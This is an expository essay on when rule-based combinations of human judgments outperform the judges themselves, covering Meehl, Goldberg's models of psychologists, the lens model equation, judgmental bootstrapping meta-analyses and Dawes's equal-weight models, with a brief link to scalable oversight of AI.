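# When combining human judgments by rule outperforms the people who made them

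## What it means for a combination to outperform its judges

Many professional decisions depend on one person combining several pieces of information into a single estimate, as an admissions officer does with grades and references or a doctor does with laboratory results. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared such estimates with those produced by a fixed rule, and the rule has usually done as well as the person or better. The exact result depends on how accuracy is measured and whom the rule has to beat.

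Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, analysed judgments that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on each patient's 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that clinicians use in diagnosis. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

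A person who estimates, predicts or rates something in this way is a judge, and one with training in the field, like these psychologists, is an expert judge. The 11 scores are cues, which are information a judge can use. The diagnosis is the criterion, the value against which the researcher checks the judgment. The diagnosis is also somebody's opinion, which is common for criteria in this literature. A judge's validity is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The typical psychologist in Goldberg's data had a validity of .28.

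A correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings. A psychologist who placed every patient two steps too high would have the same validity as one who got the level right. If the psychologists had stated probabilities instead, their calibration and Brier scores could also be measured. A judge is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the patients given a 70 percent chance of psychosis turn out to be psychotic. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the patient is psychotic and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the patient is psychotic and 0.49 if not.

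Good calibration alone does not show that a judge can tell one patient from another. In Goldberg's sample of 861 patients, 47 percent were psychotic, so a judge who gave every patient a 47 percent chance of being psychotic would have been perfectly calibrated. That judge's Brier score would have been about 0.25, the same as for answering 50 percent every time.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 50 and four judges estimate it at 52, 56, 60 and 64. Their errors are 2, 6, 10 and 14, and the mean of the squared errors is 84. The average of the four estimates is 58, which is 8 too high. The estimates also scatter around 58, with a variance (mean squared distance from the average) of 20. These numbers fit together exactly:

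mean squared error = bias² + variance

84 = 64 + 20

This is because each judge's error is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and the group's average and the other between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum gives the square of each difference plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across the judges because their differences from the group's average add up to zero.

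Bias is error that remains when people repeat or average their judgments, because it points the same way each time. Noise is scatter among judgments that ought to agree. Averaging the four estimates removes the 20 due to noise and leaves the 64 due to bias. The same arithmetic applies to one judge who estimates the same thing on four different days. Goldberg described this kind of noise when he wrote that the clinician "has his days", meaning that boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently. When several judges err in the same direction, as these four do, adding more judges of the same kind will not shrink their shared error.

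Because a variance cannot be negative, the identity guarantees that the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. This is true of any group, expert or not. But a single member can still be more accurate than the average. The judge who said 52 has a squared error of only 4, far less than the average's. If the four had said 44, 48, 52 and 56, their average of 50 would have been exactly right, and more accurate than any of them.

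### The average judge, the best judge and the average of the group

A claim that a combination "beats the judges" can therefore mean several things. The easiest standard to beat is the average judge, meaning the expected accuracy of a group member picked at random. A harder one is the accuracy of the plain average of the group's ratings, which requires every judge to rate every case. The hardest is usually the best judge. Goldberg's data allow all three comparisons on the same patients and also include a "model" of each psychologist, a formula built to imitate that psychologist's ratings.

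| Source of the ratings | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best possible linear weighting of the 11 scores | .46 |
| Simple formula based on outcomes | .44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Plain average of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | .14 |

Readers can support the claim that models of psychologists outperform psychologists by comparing .31 with .28, or dispute it by citing .35 or .39. The numbers are correct in both cases, and a fair amount of the dispute over these methods comes from people choosing different comparisons in this way.

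The best judge is an awkward standard because one can usually identify that person only after the outcomes are known. In all seven of Goldberg's patient samples, the plain average of the psychologists' judgments was more accurate than the typical psychologist. The most accurate psychologist did better still, but who that was changed from sample to sample. Part of the best judge's .39 therefore reflects the luck of being chosen afterwards. Meehl had raised this problem in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that set off the modern debate. An extract in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* shows Meehl asking whether good clinicians stay good, or whether the best one is only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" among guessers of about equal skill. Answering that would take repeated measurements of the same people over time.

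Whether a formula outperforms its judges can depend on whether it is compared with the average judge or the best one. In two studies in Meehl's book, the formula was more accurate than the average judge but not the best. In one, 14 counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students entering college, each after an interview of 45 minutes or more. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high-school rank had a smaller average error than the counselors did. Eleven of the counselors were less accurate than the equation and three were more accurate, though not by more than chance could explain. In the other study, three members of the Harvard freshman dean's office and a formula each predicted the grades of 100 students. All four validities were in the .60s, and the formula's was the second highest, but the best judge's lead was too small to trust.

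Comparisons with the group's plain average were rarer in the early work. As *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* points out, Meehl often based his case on correlations between individual people's predictions and outcomes. A formula that beats the typical clinician by a few points might well be less accurate than the average of ten clinicians, though that average would take ten times as much of clinicians' time.

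### Three ways to get a formula

Formulas differ in where their weights come from. An outcome-fitted model gets its weights from past cases with known criterion values. A statistical procedure, usually linear regression, picks the weights that bring the formula's outputs as close as possible to those values. The weights also fit chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting, so a fair test uses new cases.

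To model a judge, researchers use the same procedure but fit the formula to the judge's own ratings instead of the criterion. Goldberg fitted 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings this way, without using the hospitals' diagnoses. Using such a formula in place of the judge is called judgmental bootstrapping.

An equal-weight model requires no fitting. It puts the cues on one scale, gives each the right sign and adds them up. The sociologist Ernest Burgess did roughly this in 1928 with the records of men who had come before the Illinois parole board. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that Burgess scored 21 factors as 0 or 1 and counted them. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors, one reoffended; of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess was scoring men whose outcomes were already known, which makes the method look better than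 it would on new cases. A model without fitted weights can also still depend on knowledge of outcomes, since somebody had to decide which 21 factors to count and in which direction. Goldberg's formula with a validity of .44 is a similar hybrid. It adds three of the test scores and subtracts two, all with the same weight, but Goldberg classes it as actuarial, a term for rules drawn from recorded outcomes.

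The literature's terms make these formulas easy to confuse. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls models fitted to outcomes "proper" and nearly all others, including models of a judge, "improper". Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, separate models of past outcomes from models of judges when they describe their method, but they open by crediting Meehl's 1954 book with demonstrating bootstrapping, even though most of what Meehl reviewed was not bootstrapping.

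### The evidence for formulas fitted to outcomes

Meehl asked whether a formula or a clinician, given the same information about a person, better predicts what that person will do. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) restate two rules for this comparison: both sides should work from identical data, and the formula must not benefit from overfitting. Researchers often broke the first rule, mostly by giving the clinicians more data. In a study of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota, for example, a clerk put high-school rank and one test score into an equation. The counselors had both numbers, several further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Among the men, the validities were .45 for the equation and .35 for the counselors. Among the women, they were .70 and .69. The methods did not differ significantly.

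Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula's predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Nearly all the predicted outcomes were success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly.

The individual studies are also less clear-cut than the tally suggests. Burgess compared the parole count with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. By Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count, but their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent. Recht, using a cut-off of ten favourable factors, puts the count at 86 percent for success and 51 percent for failure. The psychiatrists could also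 set doubtful cases aside, while the count had to classify everyone.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) provided a larger body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were on average about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the clinician in 6 to 16 percent. In the breakdown that Recht cites, the formula was better in 46 percent, the clinician in just under 6 percent, and the remaining 48 percent were close to ties. The pattern held regardless of the judges' experience, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. Recht also reports a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which the statistical method was better in 52 percent of 48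 comparisons, the clinician was better in 10 percent, and the rest were about even.

The usual summary, that formulas beat experts, slightly overstates the result, because the two perform similarly about half the time. The practical case for a formula is that it seldom does much worse than the experts and that a clerk can apply it.

Recht argues that the result should surprise nobody. Take all the patients who have identical scores, and let q be the share of them who are psychotic. Anyone who works only from the scores has to give all these patients the same probability, p. The average Brier score for the group is then

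q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The predictor cannot change the last term. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the rate in the group. If 70 percent of such patients are psychotic, answering 70 percent scores 0.21 and answering 90 percent scores 0.25, no matter how much clinical insight went into the 90. A formula fitted to enough past outcomes estimates q directly, and it will be hard to beat as long as future patients resemble past ones. When the population changes, the formula loses its advantage, and Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

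This argument explains why outcome-fitted models succeed, but their record is not evidence for the other models, because every step of the argument depends on q, which comes from recorded outcomes. A model of the judge contains only the judge's beliefs about q, and an equal-weight model contains only the assumptions somebody made in choosing the cues and their signs. Either may predict well, but each needs its own evidence. Meehl's book has some, since eight of its 15 studies with several cues used weights based on judgment or another makeshift method, though the tally does not separate them from the rest. Goldberg's figures suggest how much the gains can differ. On the same 861 patients, the outcome-based formula improved on the typical psychologist by .16, and the typical model of a psychologist did so by .03.

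### Judging without outcomes

The difference matters for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. An overseer might have to decide whether a long piece of research is sound, or whether a large program does anything its users would object to. Some of these tasks have a clear criterion, such as whether a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof. In many others, the outcome comes years too late, is the harm that oversight was meant to prevent, or is just another human opinion of doubtful accuracy. There are then no suitable outcomes for fitting a model or for identifying the best overseer. Goldberg described a psychologist in a similar position, who estimates the risk for each caller to a suicide prevention centre but learns only occasionally, and unreliably, what became of them. Goldberg proposed the model of the judge for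 such settings. Testing it, however, required patients whose diagnoses were known, and Goldberg acknowledged that applying the result to cases without known outcomes was an assumption.

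## Replacing a judge with a linear model of the judge

To build a model of a judge, an analyst needs the judge's ratings and the cues behind them, but no outcomes. Suppose an admissions officer rates 150 applicants from 1 to 10, using their grades, a test score and a score for their references. The analyst runs a linear regression that predicts the officer's ratings from the three cues. The result is a formula of the form

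predicted rating = a + b₁ × grades + b₂ × test score + b₃ × references

The regression supplies the constant a and the three weights. From then on, a clerk types in the three numbers for each new applicant, and the formula's output replaces the officer's rating.

The model gives two applicants with the same three numbers the same rating, even if the officer would have given one a 6 on a bad day and the other a 7 on a good day. Any gain in accuracy comes from leaving out the part of the officer's ratings that a weighted sum of the cues cannot reproduce. Some of that part is noise, but some may be good judgment, such as forgiving a low test score only when the references are outstanding. The model does better than the officer if the noise hurt the officer's accuracy more than this judgment helped it.

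The formula need not describe how the officer thinks. Goldberg could point to ten years of research in which simple regressions predicted clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians' own reliability allowed. But the formula will also repeat the officer's mistakes. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes an early case that Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, wrote about in 1923. Experts had rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to their ratings matched those ratings closely, but it correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Both the experts and the formula put too much weight on the length of the ear.

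In an experiment Yntema and Torgerson reported in 1961, six people learned to judge the "worth" of 180 ellipses. Worth increased with an ellipse's size, thinness and brownness. After 11 days of practice with the correct answers supplied, the participants rated all the ellipses without help. According to Armstrong, their ratings had an average correlation of .84 with the true worth, while linear models of their ratings reached .89, even though the true rule was not linear.

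Models also save time. Armstrong describes 12 physicians who each read 200 applications for hospital internships and then met for two full days. The reading and meetings took about 64 physician-days. With a model, a clerk could have entered the data in less than a day. But someone must first rate enough cases to fit the model, and Armstrong roughly advises using more than 100 real ones.

### The lens model equation

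Researchers compare judges with their models by means of a formula from 1964 called the lens model equation. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing the world through a set of cues, as if through a lens. The equation requires two regressions on the same cases. One predicts the criterion from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's ratings from the cues. Four correlations then describe the situation:

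- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and its predicted values. It measures how predictable the outcome is from a weighted sum of these cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and their predicted values. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predicted values. It measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones.
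- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the formula in the right direction, perhaps because of information that is not among the cues.

The judge's validity, rₐ, is then

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The equation follows from splitting the criterion and the ratings each into a part predicted from the cues and a leftover part. When the criterion and the ratings are scaled to a variance of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the leftovers have standard deviations of √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). A leftover from a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, including both predicted parts. The judge's validity therefore has only two sources, the correlation between the predicted parts and the correlation between the leftovers, which correspond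 to the two terms of the equation.

The model's output is the predicted part of the ratings alone. That removes the C term, and it also removes Rₛ, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the units. The model's validity is therefore

rₘ = G Rₑ

Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives Goldberg's result:

rₘ − rₐ = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The model outperforms the judge when the first term, the gain from consistency, is larger than the second, the value of what the model leaves out. If the judge follows a weighted sum perfectly, Rₛ is 1, both terms are zero, and the model performs the same as the judge. The second term is also zero if a weighted sum predicts the criterion perfectly, so that Rₑ is 1, or if C is zero. In either case, the model outperforms any judge with positive validity whose Rₛ is below 1.

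Rₛ can fall below 1 because the judge's ratings are noisy, or because the judge applies, with perfect reliability, a rule too complicated for the linear model to capture. The only way to separate the two is to have the judge rate the same cases again.

### Goldberg's psychologists and their models

For the 29 psychologists and 861 patients in the previous section, the average values were .68 for G, .46 for Rₑ, .77 for Rₛ and .08 for C. The model's validity should therefore be .68 × .46, or .31. The gain from consistency is .31 × .23, or about .07, and the loss is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .05. The net gain is just under .03, which raised the typical validity from .28 to .31.

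With the other three values fixed, C would have to exceed about .13 for the typical psychologist to beat the model. Meehl had chosen this task partly because clinicians believed it would favour them. They thought psychotic and neurotic patients differed in the pattern of their scores, which a formula that just adds the scores should miss. The positive C suggests that the psychologists picked up a little of this pattern, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

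Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The largest gain was .07, and no psychologist beat the corresponding model by more than about .01. But the results differed between the seven groups of patients, even though the same psychologists read the same questionnaire. In one group of 181, the typical psychologist had a validity of .20 and the typical model only .13. G was .24 and C was .19, so the psychologists' weights were poor, but their departures from those weights contained useful information. A model that outperforms a judge on one population may therefore do worse than the judge on another.

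These comparisons fitted and tested the models on the same patients. Goldberg also fitted each model on part of the sample and compared it with the psychologist on the rest. With 430 patients for fitting, 86 percent of the models were still more accurate than the psychologist. The share was 79 percent with 123 patients and 72 percent with 86. The average gain fell from .03 to .02.

The decline was steeper in a group of 200 patients from a single setting, where the psychologists had been most accurate. When Goldberg fitted and tested the models on the whole group, all 29 were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled, by .05 on average. When he fitted them on only 33 patients, 62 percent were more accurate, by an average of .01. Each model had eleven weights, too many to estimate from 33 ratings without overfitting.

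### Why modelling did not improve the average of all 29

Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient to form a "composite judge" and fitted a model to those averages. The model was slightly less accurate than the composite judge.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | .68 | .72 |
| Rₑ | .46 | .46 |
| Rₛ | .77 | .89 |
| C | .08 | .13 |
| Gain from consistency | .07 | .04 |
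| Loss from what the model leaves out | .05 | .05 |
| Validity of the ratings | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model | .31 | .33 |

Averaging 29 ratings cancels most of the noise, so the average follows a weighted sum much more closely than the typical psychologist does, and a model has little inconsistency left to remove. The remaining departures from the weighted sum are those the psychologists share, and C shows that these were more informative than a single psychologist's. Given the other values for the composite, a C of about .09 would have been enough for the composite to beat its model, and its C was .13.

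Modelling and averaging both remove noise, so each can partly substitute for the other. For these patients, averaging worked better, and it also kept the judges' useful departures from the linear model. Goldberg advised modelling the composite when experts' time is scarce. This lowers validity by .02, but the experts only have to judge the first batch of cases.

Other studies have not always had the same result. Armstrong describes a study by Roose and Doherty in which 16 managers predicted the success of life insurance salesmen, and a model of their consensus did not improve on their combined forecast. But in Dawes's study of graduate admissions, a model did better than the average rating of a committee. The median number of raters was only five, so averaging may have left much of the noise. Noise can hardly explain the result of Wiggins and Kohen's 1971 study. They asked 98 psychology students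 to predict the first-year grades of 110 graduate students, and most of the models of individual students were more accurate than the students' combined forecast. The students may have shared a habit that hurt their accuracy, such as overreacting to one unusual score, which averaging would preserve and a linear model would smooth out.

Finding one judge whose model beats the composite, and using only that model, would take even less work. In Goldberg's data the best individual model had a validity of .43, but he found no way to identify it without the diagnoses. A psychologist's Rₛ was unrelated to accuracy. Psychologists whose ratings resembled the composite had models about as good as the composite, while the models of those who differed from it were either much better or much worse.

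### Gains across many tasks

Colin Camerer reviewed such studies in 1981. According to Armstrong's summary, he found that models closely reproduce experts' predictions and concluded that using the models should improve judgment under "almost any realistic task conditions".

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers a much larger collection of lens model studies, with 259 task environments from 78 papers and about 320,000 individual judgments. Mean validity was .55 for the judges and .64 for their models. The average G was .81, far higher than in Goldberg's data, and the average C was only .05. Many of the environments were laboratory tasks with two or three cues, in which participants could learn the right weights through practice.

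The gain varied with the task and the judges:

| Environments | Judges | Models | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue values supplied | .55 | .64 | .10 |
| Judges had to work out cue values | .60 | .63 | .05 |
| No overlap between cues | .61 | .72 | .11 |
| High overlap between cues | .54 | .58 | .04 |
| Laboratory | .56 | .66 | .10 |
| Field | .52 | .57 | .06 |
| Novices | .56 | .67 | .11 |
| Some training | .59 | .61 | .05 |
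| Experts | .49 | .51 | .01 |

(The gains do not always equal the difference between the columns, because of rounding and because some studies lacked some of the figures.)

The figure for experts matters most to anyone who wants to replace professionals with models of themselves. It comes from only 27 environments, but the equation shows the reason for it. The experts were about as consistent as everyone else, with an average Rₛ of .83, but their average C was .17, compared with .03 for novices, so their departures from a weighted sum improved their accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth also ran regressions to separate the effects of the features, and the results largely agree with the table. Models had a larger advantage when outcomes were more predictable and judges less consistent. They had a smaller advantage when judges had more expertise or had to work out the cue values themselves, and when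 the cues overlapped.

Opportunities to learn are an exception. The raw average gain is larger in environments where judges could learn than where they could not (.10 versus .07), but the relationship reverses in the regression, which controls for the other features.

Kaufmann and Wittmann restricted their meta-analysis to judgments resembling real-life decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks, the average gain was .07, with .12 for novices and .03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, which includes zero. The meta-analysis shares many studies with Karelaia and Hogarth's, so it does not independently confirm their results.

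Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer a larger estimate of .23, which they obtained by correcting 44 of the tasks for measurement error and similar problems. In that analysis, experts gained more than novices (.22 against .17). The correction estimates what the gain would be if measurement were perfect. Someone deciding whether to adopt a model has to work with imperfect measurements, so the uncorrected .07 is the better guide.

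Their text also reports that models did better on 42 of the 52 tasks, but the individual results they list contain 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. The largest losses, between .14 and .19, all come from one study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. That study used ten cues and only 30 profiles, so these figures are rough. Models also did worse than general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant (−.05), interpreters of lie-detector charts (−.06) and students forecasting sales (−.07). Another loss, for 29 clinicians rating 181 psychiatric profiles, appears to come from the same group of patients on which Goldberg's models did badly. The model and the forecasters tied on four kinds of weather forecast.

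### Computed gains and tested gains

The analysts calculated most of the figures in these meta-analyses by multiplying G and Rₑ from the published studies and subtracting the judges' validity, rather than by testing models on new cases. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test these models, and describe their analysis as a way to find where models are likely to help most.

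Computed gains call for caution, partly because the model has been scored on the same ratings that set its weights. Goldberg's tests suggest that this matters a great deal with 30 cases but little with more than 100. Each judge made between 25 and 91 judgments in the middle half of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, though the simpler tasks had few weights to estimate.

The other reason is how missing values of C were handled. Many laboratory papers did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which they considered reasonable given how experimenters had constructed the tasks. But when C is zero, the difference between model and judge is G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ), which cannot be negative if the judge's validity is positive. If an analyst then uses the equation to fill in a missing validity, the model is certain to outperform the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that this explains why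 models seemed to gain more in the laboratory than in the field.

Computed gains can be badly wrong, as an extreme result in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list shows. For eight students predicting other people's scores on an attitude scale, the list gives gains of .73 and .67, which would be enormous on a measure with a maximum of 1. The same entry also gives a figure of .08 from Camerer's review.

Armstrong collected eleven direct comparisons of experts with models of those experts. By his count, the models were more accurate in eight, tied with the experts in two and less accurate in one. He calls the gains generally substantial, but in five of the eleven comparisons the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same observations. Among the other six, Armstrong rates the gain as large in three, modest in one (Goldberg's) and negligible in one. The remaining comparison showed a small loss.

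The three large gains come from small samples. Dawes's admissions study tested the model on 19 students, another study followed 57 job applicants rated by three interviewers, and the third tested models of five securities analysts on a handful of stocks. The loss comes from by far the largest sample. In that study, by Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 116 interviewers assessed 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated .230 with later disciplinary problems, and their models' predictions correlated .216. Armstrong points out that the interviewers favoured independence of mind in conscripts, which has no obvious connection to discipline, and that the models applied this preference every time.

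The salesmen study shows how much the method of comparison matters. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a loss of .08 for the models, but Armstrong reports that the models did slightly better than the individual managers on 160 salesmen whom the researchers had kept out of the fitting.

### The dispute over bankruptcy predictions

In a study published in 1976, Libby had 43 bank loan officers judge which of 60 large industrial corporations had gone bankrupt, using five cues for each. Libby then fitted a model to each officer's judgments and concluded that the officers were more accurate than their models. According to Armstrong, only 23 percent of the models beat the officer they were fitted to.

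Goldberg replied in the same year that the problem was severe skew in the cues, with most corporations bunched together and a few at extreme values. Because a regression minimises squared errors, a few extreme cases can change the weights greatly, so that the formula poorly describes how the officer treats ordinary companies. Goldberg transformed the cues to reduce the skew and refitted the models, and 72 percent of them then beat their officers.

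Although the reversal is large, the average gain in Goldberg's reanalysis is small, at .03 according to Kaufmann and Wittmann. The officers were also fairly consistent, which left limited room for a model to help. When Libby showed them ten of the companies twice, they gave the same answer 89 percent of the time.

Goldberg's objection was sound, since an analyst can see that a cue is skewed without knowing any outcomes and should deal with it before fitting anything. But he made the change after Libby's result was known, and the models were fitted and tested on the same 60 companies. The same officer can be modeled in more than one way because an analyst has to choose the scale for every cue, and in this case the choice determined whether the officers or their models predicted better. Without outcomes, nobody can check afterwards whether the choice was a good one.

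### A large experiment on temperature forecasts

Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, ran a much larger, preregistered experiment. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate each month's average high temperature in three cities. One city was in the United States (the easy environment), one was abroad but in the northern hemisphere (the harder one), and one was in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed and knowledge of American weather is misleading. Half of the participants could first choose one of 18 American metropolitan areas and see a curve of its temperatures.

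The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, rather than a straight line, to each participant's 12 estimates for each city, with the month as the only cue. Without the American curve to help them, participants were off by an average of 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit, and replacing their estimates with the fitted curve reduced the error by 0.75 degrees. With the American curve, they were off by 12.7 degrees, and the replacement reduced the error by 0.63 degrees. Both reductions are about 5 percent of the error and statistically very clear.

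The gain from modelling depended strongly on the environment. Among participants who had help, the published averages imply that modelling increased the error by about 0.1 degrees in the easy environment, which Hardy and colleagues describe as no clear effect. It reduced the error by about 0.7 degrees in the harder environment and by about 1.3 degrees in the misleading one. Seeing an American curve had the opposite pattern, reducing the error by 4.8 degrees in the easy environment, 3.4 in the harder one and 2.0 in the misleading one.

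This is encouraging for people who need a model in an unfamiliar setting, but the experiment did not test the models on new cases either. The researchers scored each curve on the same 12 months they had fitted it to. The curves never used the true temperatures, so the comparison with the participants' own estimates is fair, but it does not show how well such a model would do on a city the participant had not judged.

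It is also uncertain whether the gain in the southern cities came from removing noise. Replacing each estimate with the average of the estimates for the months before and after it worked about as well as the fitted curve. This averaging also flattens the seasons, shrinking the swing of a regular yearly cycle by about 13 percent, and the fitting method favoured flatter curves too. If someone thinks Sydney's summer is in July, flattening their curve reduces its error whether or not the original estimates were noisy. Even with both help and modelling, the average error in the southern cities was about 14.6 degrees.

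## How much the expert's weights matter

In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, thought that a model of the judge works because it keeps the expert's sound principles and drops the noise. If so, the expert's weights make the model valuable. Dawes took this back a year later, writing "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

A comparison with formulas whose weights weren't based on anyone's judgments changed Dawes's mind. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, who published the full results in 1974, rescaled every cue to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and oriented it so that higher values should go with higher values of the criterion. A computer then drew a weight for each cue from a normal distribution and dropped any minus sign. They built 10,000 of these random-weight formulas for each data set and averaged their validities. They also tried equal-weight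 models.

Dawes set out the validities side by side in 1979:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome-fitted model, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
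| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Worth of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and the equal-weight models beat both in every row. The judges' weights were clearly better than random ones only for the ellipses, where participants had practised for days with the correct answers. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat the equal-weight model, and none of the student judges did.

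Dawes and Corrigan gave the weights in every random formula the right signs, so the formulas still reflected knowledge of whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. A regression on a judge's ratings can give a cue the wrong sign, by chance or because the judge is mistaken. The table therefore suggests that these judges' weights added little beyond knowing the direction of each cue's effect.

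The five rows provide less evidence than they appear to. Both groups of students predicted the grades of the same 90 people, so the last three figures in their rows are identical. With ten cues and so few people, regression was unlikely to find good weights. On Goldberg's 861 patients, which provided plenty of data, the model fitted to outcomes easily beat equal weights.

The faculty-ratings row has the weakest evidence. The formulas' figures cover 111 students, but the admissions committee's covers only 23 of them, because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. With 23 cases, a correlation of .19 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.24 to .56, which includes the equal-weight model's .48. The committee had also admitted all the students, and choosing people by a rating narrows its spread among those chosen, which usually lowers its correlation with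 later success.

### Why different weights give similar answers

Suppose two admissions officers use the same two cues, X and Y, which are uncorrelated and on the same scale. One officer counts Y double and the other counts X double. Their scores still correlate .80, because the covariance of X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 2 + 2 = 4 and each sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The plain sum X + Y correlates .95 with either officer's score. If the cues themselves correlate .50, these figures rise to .93 and .98.

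The lens model result that validity equals G Rₑ holds for any weighted sum of the cues. If X + 2Y is the best formula and has a validity of .50, then X + Y has a validity of .47, and even 2X + Y reaches .40.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, worked out how this extends to more cues. Let v be the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean. For uncorrelated cues on one scale, the correlation between the equal-weight model and the best formula is

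1 / √(1 + v²)

When the best weights are 1 and 2, v is one third and the correlation is .95, as before. When the weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation is still .87. Positive correlations between the cues usually raise it further. With 20 cues that have an average correlation of .20, it is typically about .96 even if v² is as high as .5. The best weights also aren't very distinctive. Waller showed in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that, with three or more cues, any other set of weights belongs to an infinite family of sets that fit the data as well as one another.

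Equal weights also have an advantage over random ones, for the same reason that an average of judges has an advantage over the typical judge. If we put the outputs of all the random formulas on one scale and average them for each case, the covariance of this average with the criterion is the mean of the formulas' validities. But the average varies less than the separate outputs do, because their differences partly cancel. Dividing the same covariance by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger correlation. Since no cue gets larger random weights than another in the long run, the average is equivalent to an equal-weight model, exactly if all pairs of cues have the same correlation and approximately otherwise. This argument doesn't apply to a particular random formula, which may happen to have excellent weights.

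### How much data a fitted formula needs

Wainer (1976) argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that equal weights predict almost as well as the best weights, even when the best weights are known exactly. Wainer's theorem assumes k uncorrelated cues, each with a variance of 1, whose best weights are uniformly distributed between .25 and .75. Giving every cue a weight of .5 should then reduce the proportion of the criterion's variance explained by less than k/96 on average.

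The theorem is weaker than it looks. The loss from each cue is the square of the error in its weight, which averages 1/48 if the errors are spread evenly between −.25 and .25. Wainer got half this figure because he did not divide by the width of the range. Rozeboom, who also cites a correction that James Laughlin published in 1978, found a more serious problem. Uncorrelated cues explain a share of the variance equal to the sum of their squared weights, so this sum cannot exceed 1. Weights that vary around .5 have squares averaging more than .25, so four such cues would explain more than 100 percent of the variance. The theorem can therefore apply to at most three cues. With three, equal weights lose about 6 percent of the variance when the best formula explains about 81 percent. That loss is small, but few outcomes in the social sciences are nearly so predictable.

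Wainer also disagreed with Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, whose 1975 analysis supported equal weights in many situations but not when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Einhorn and Hogarth had the stronger argument, because collecting more data reduces the loss from estimating weights but not the loss from using equal weights. According to Laughlin's *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (1979), Wainer took a more moderate view in a later paper.

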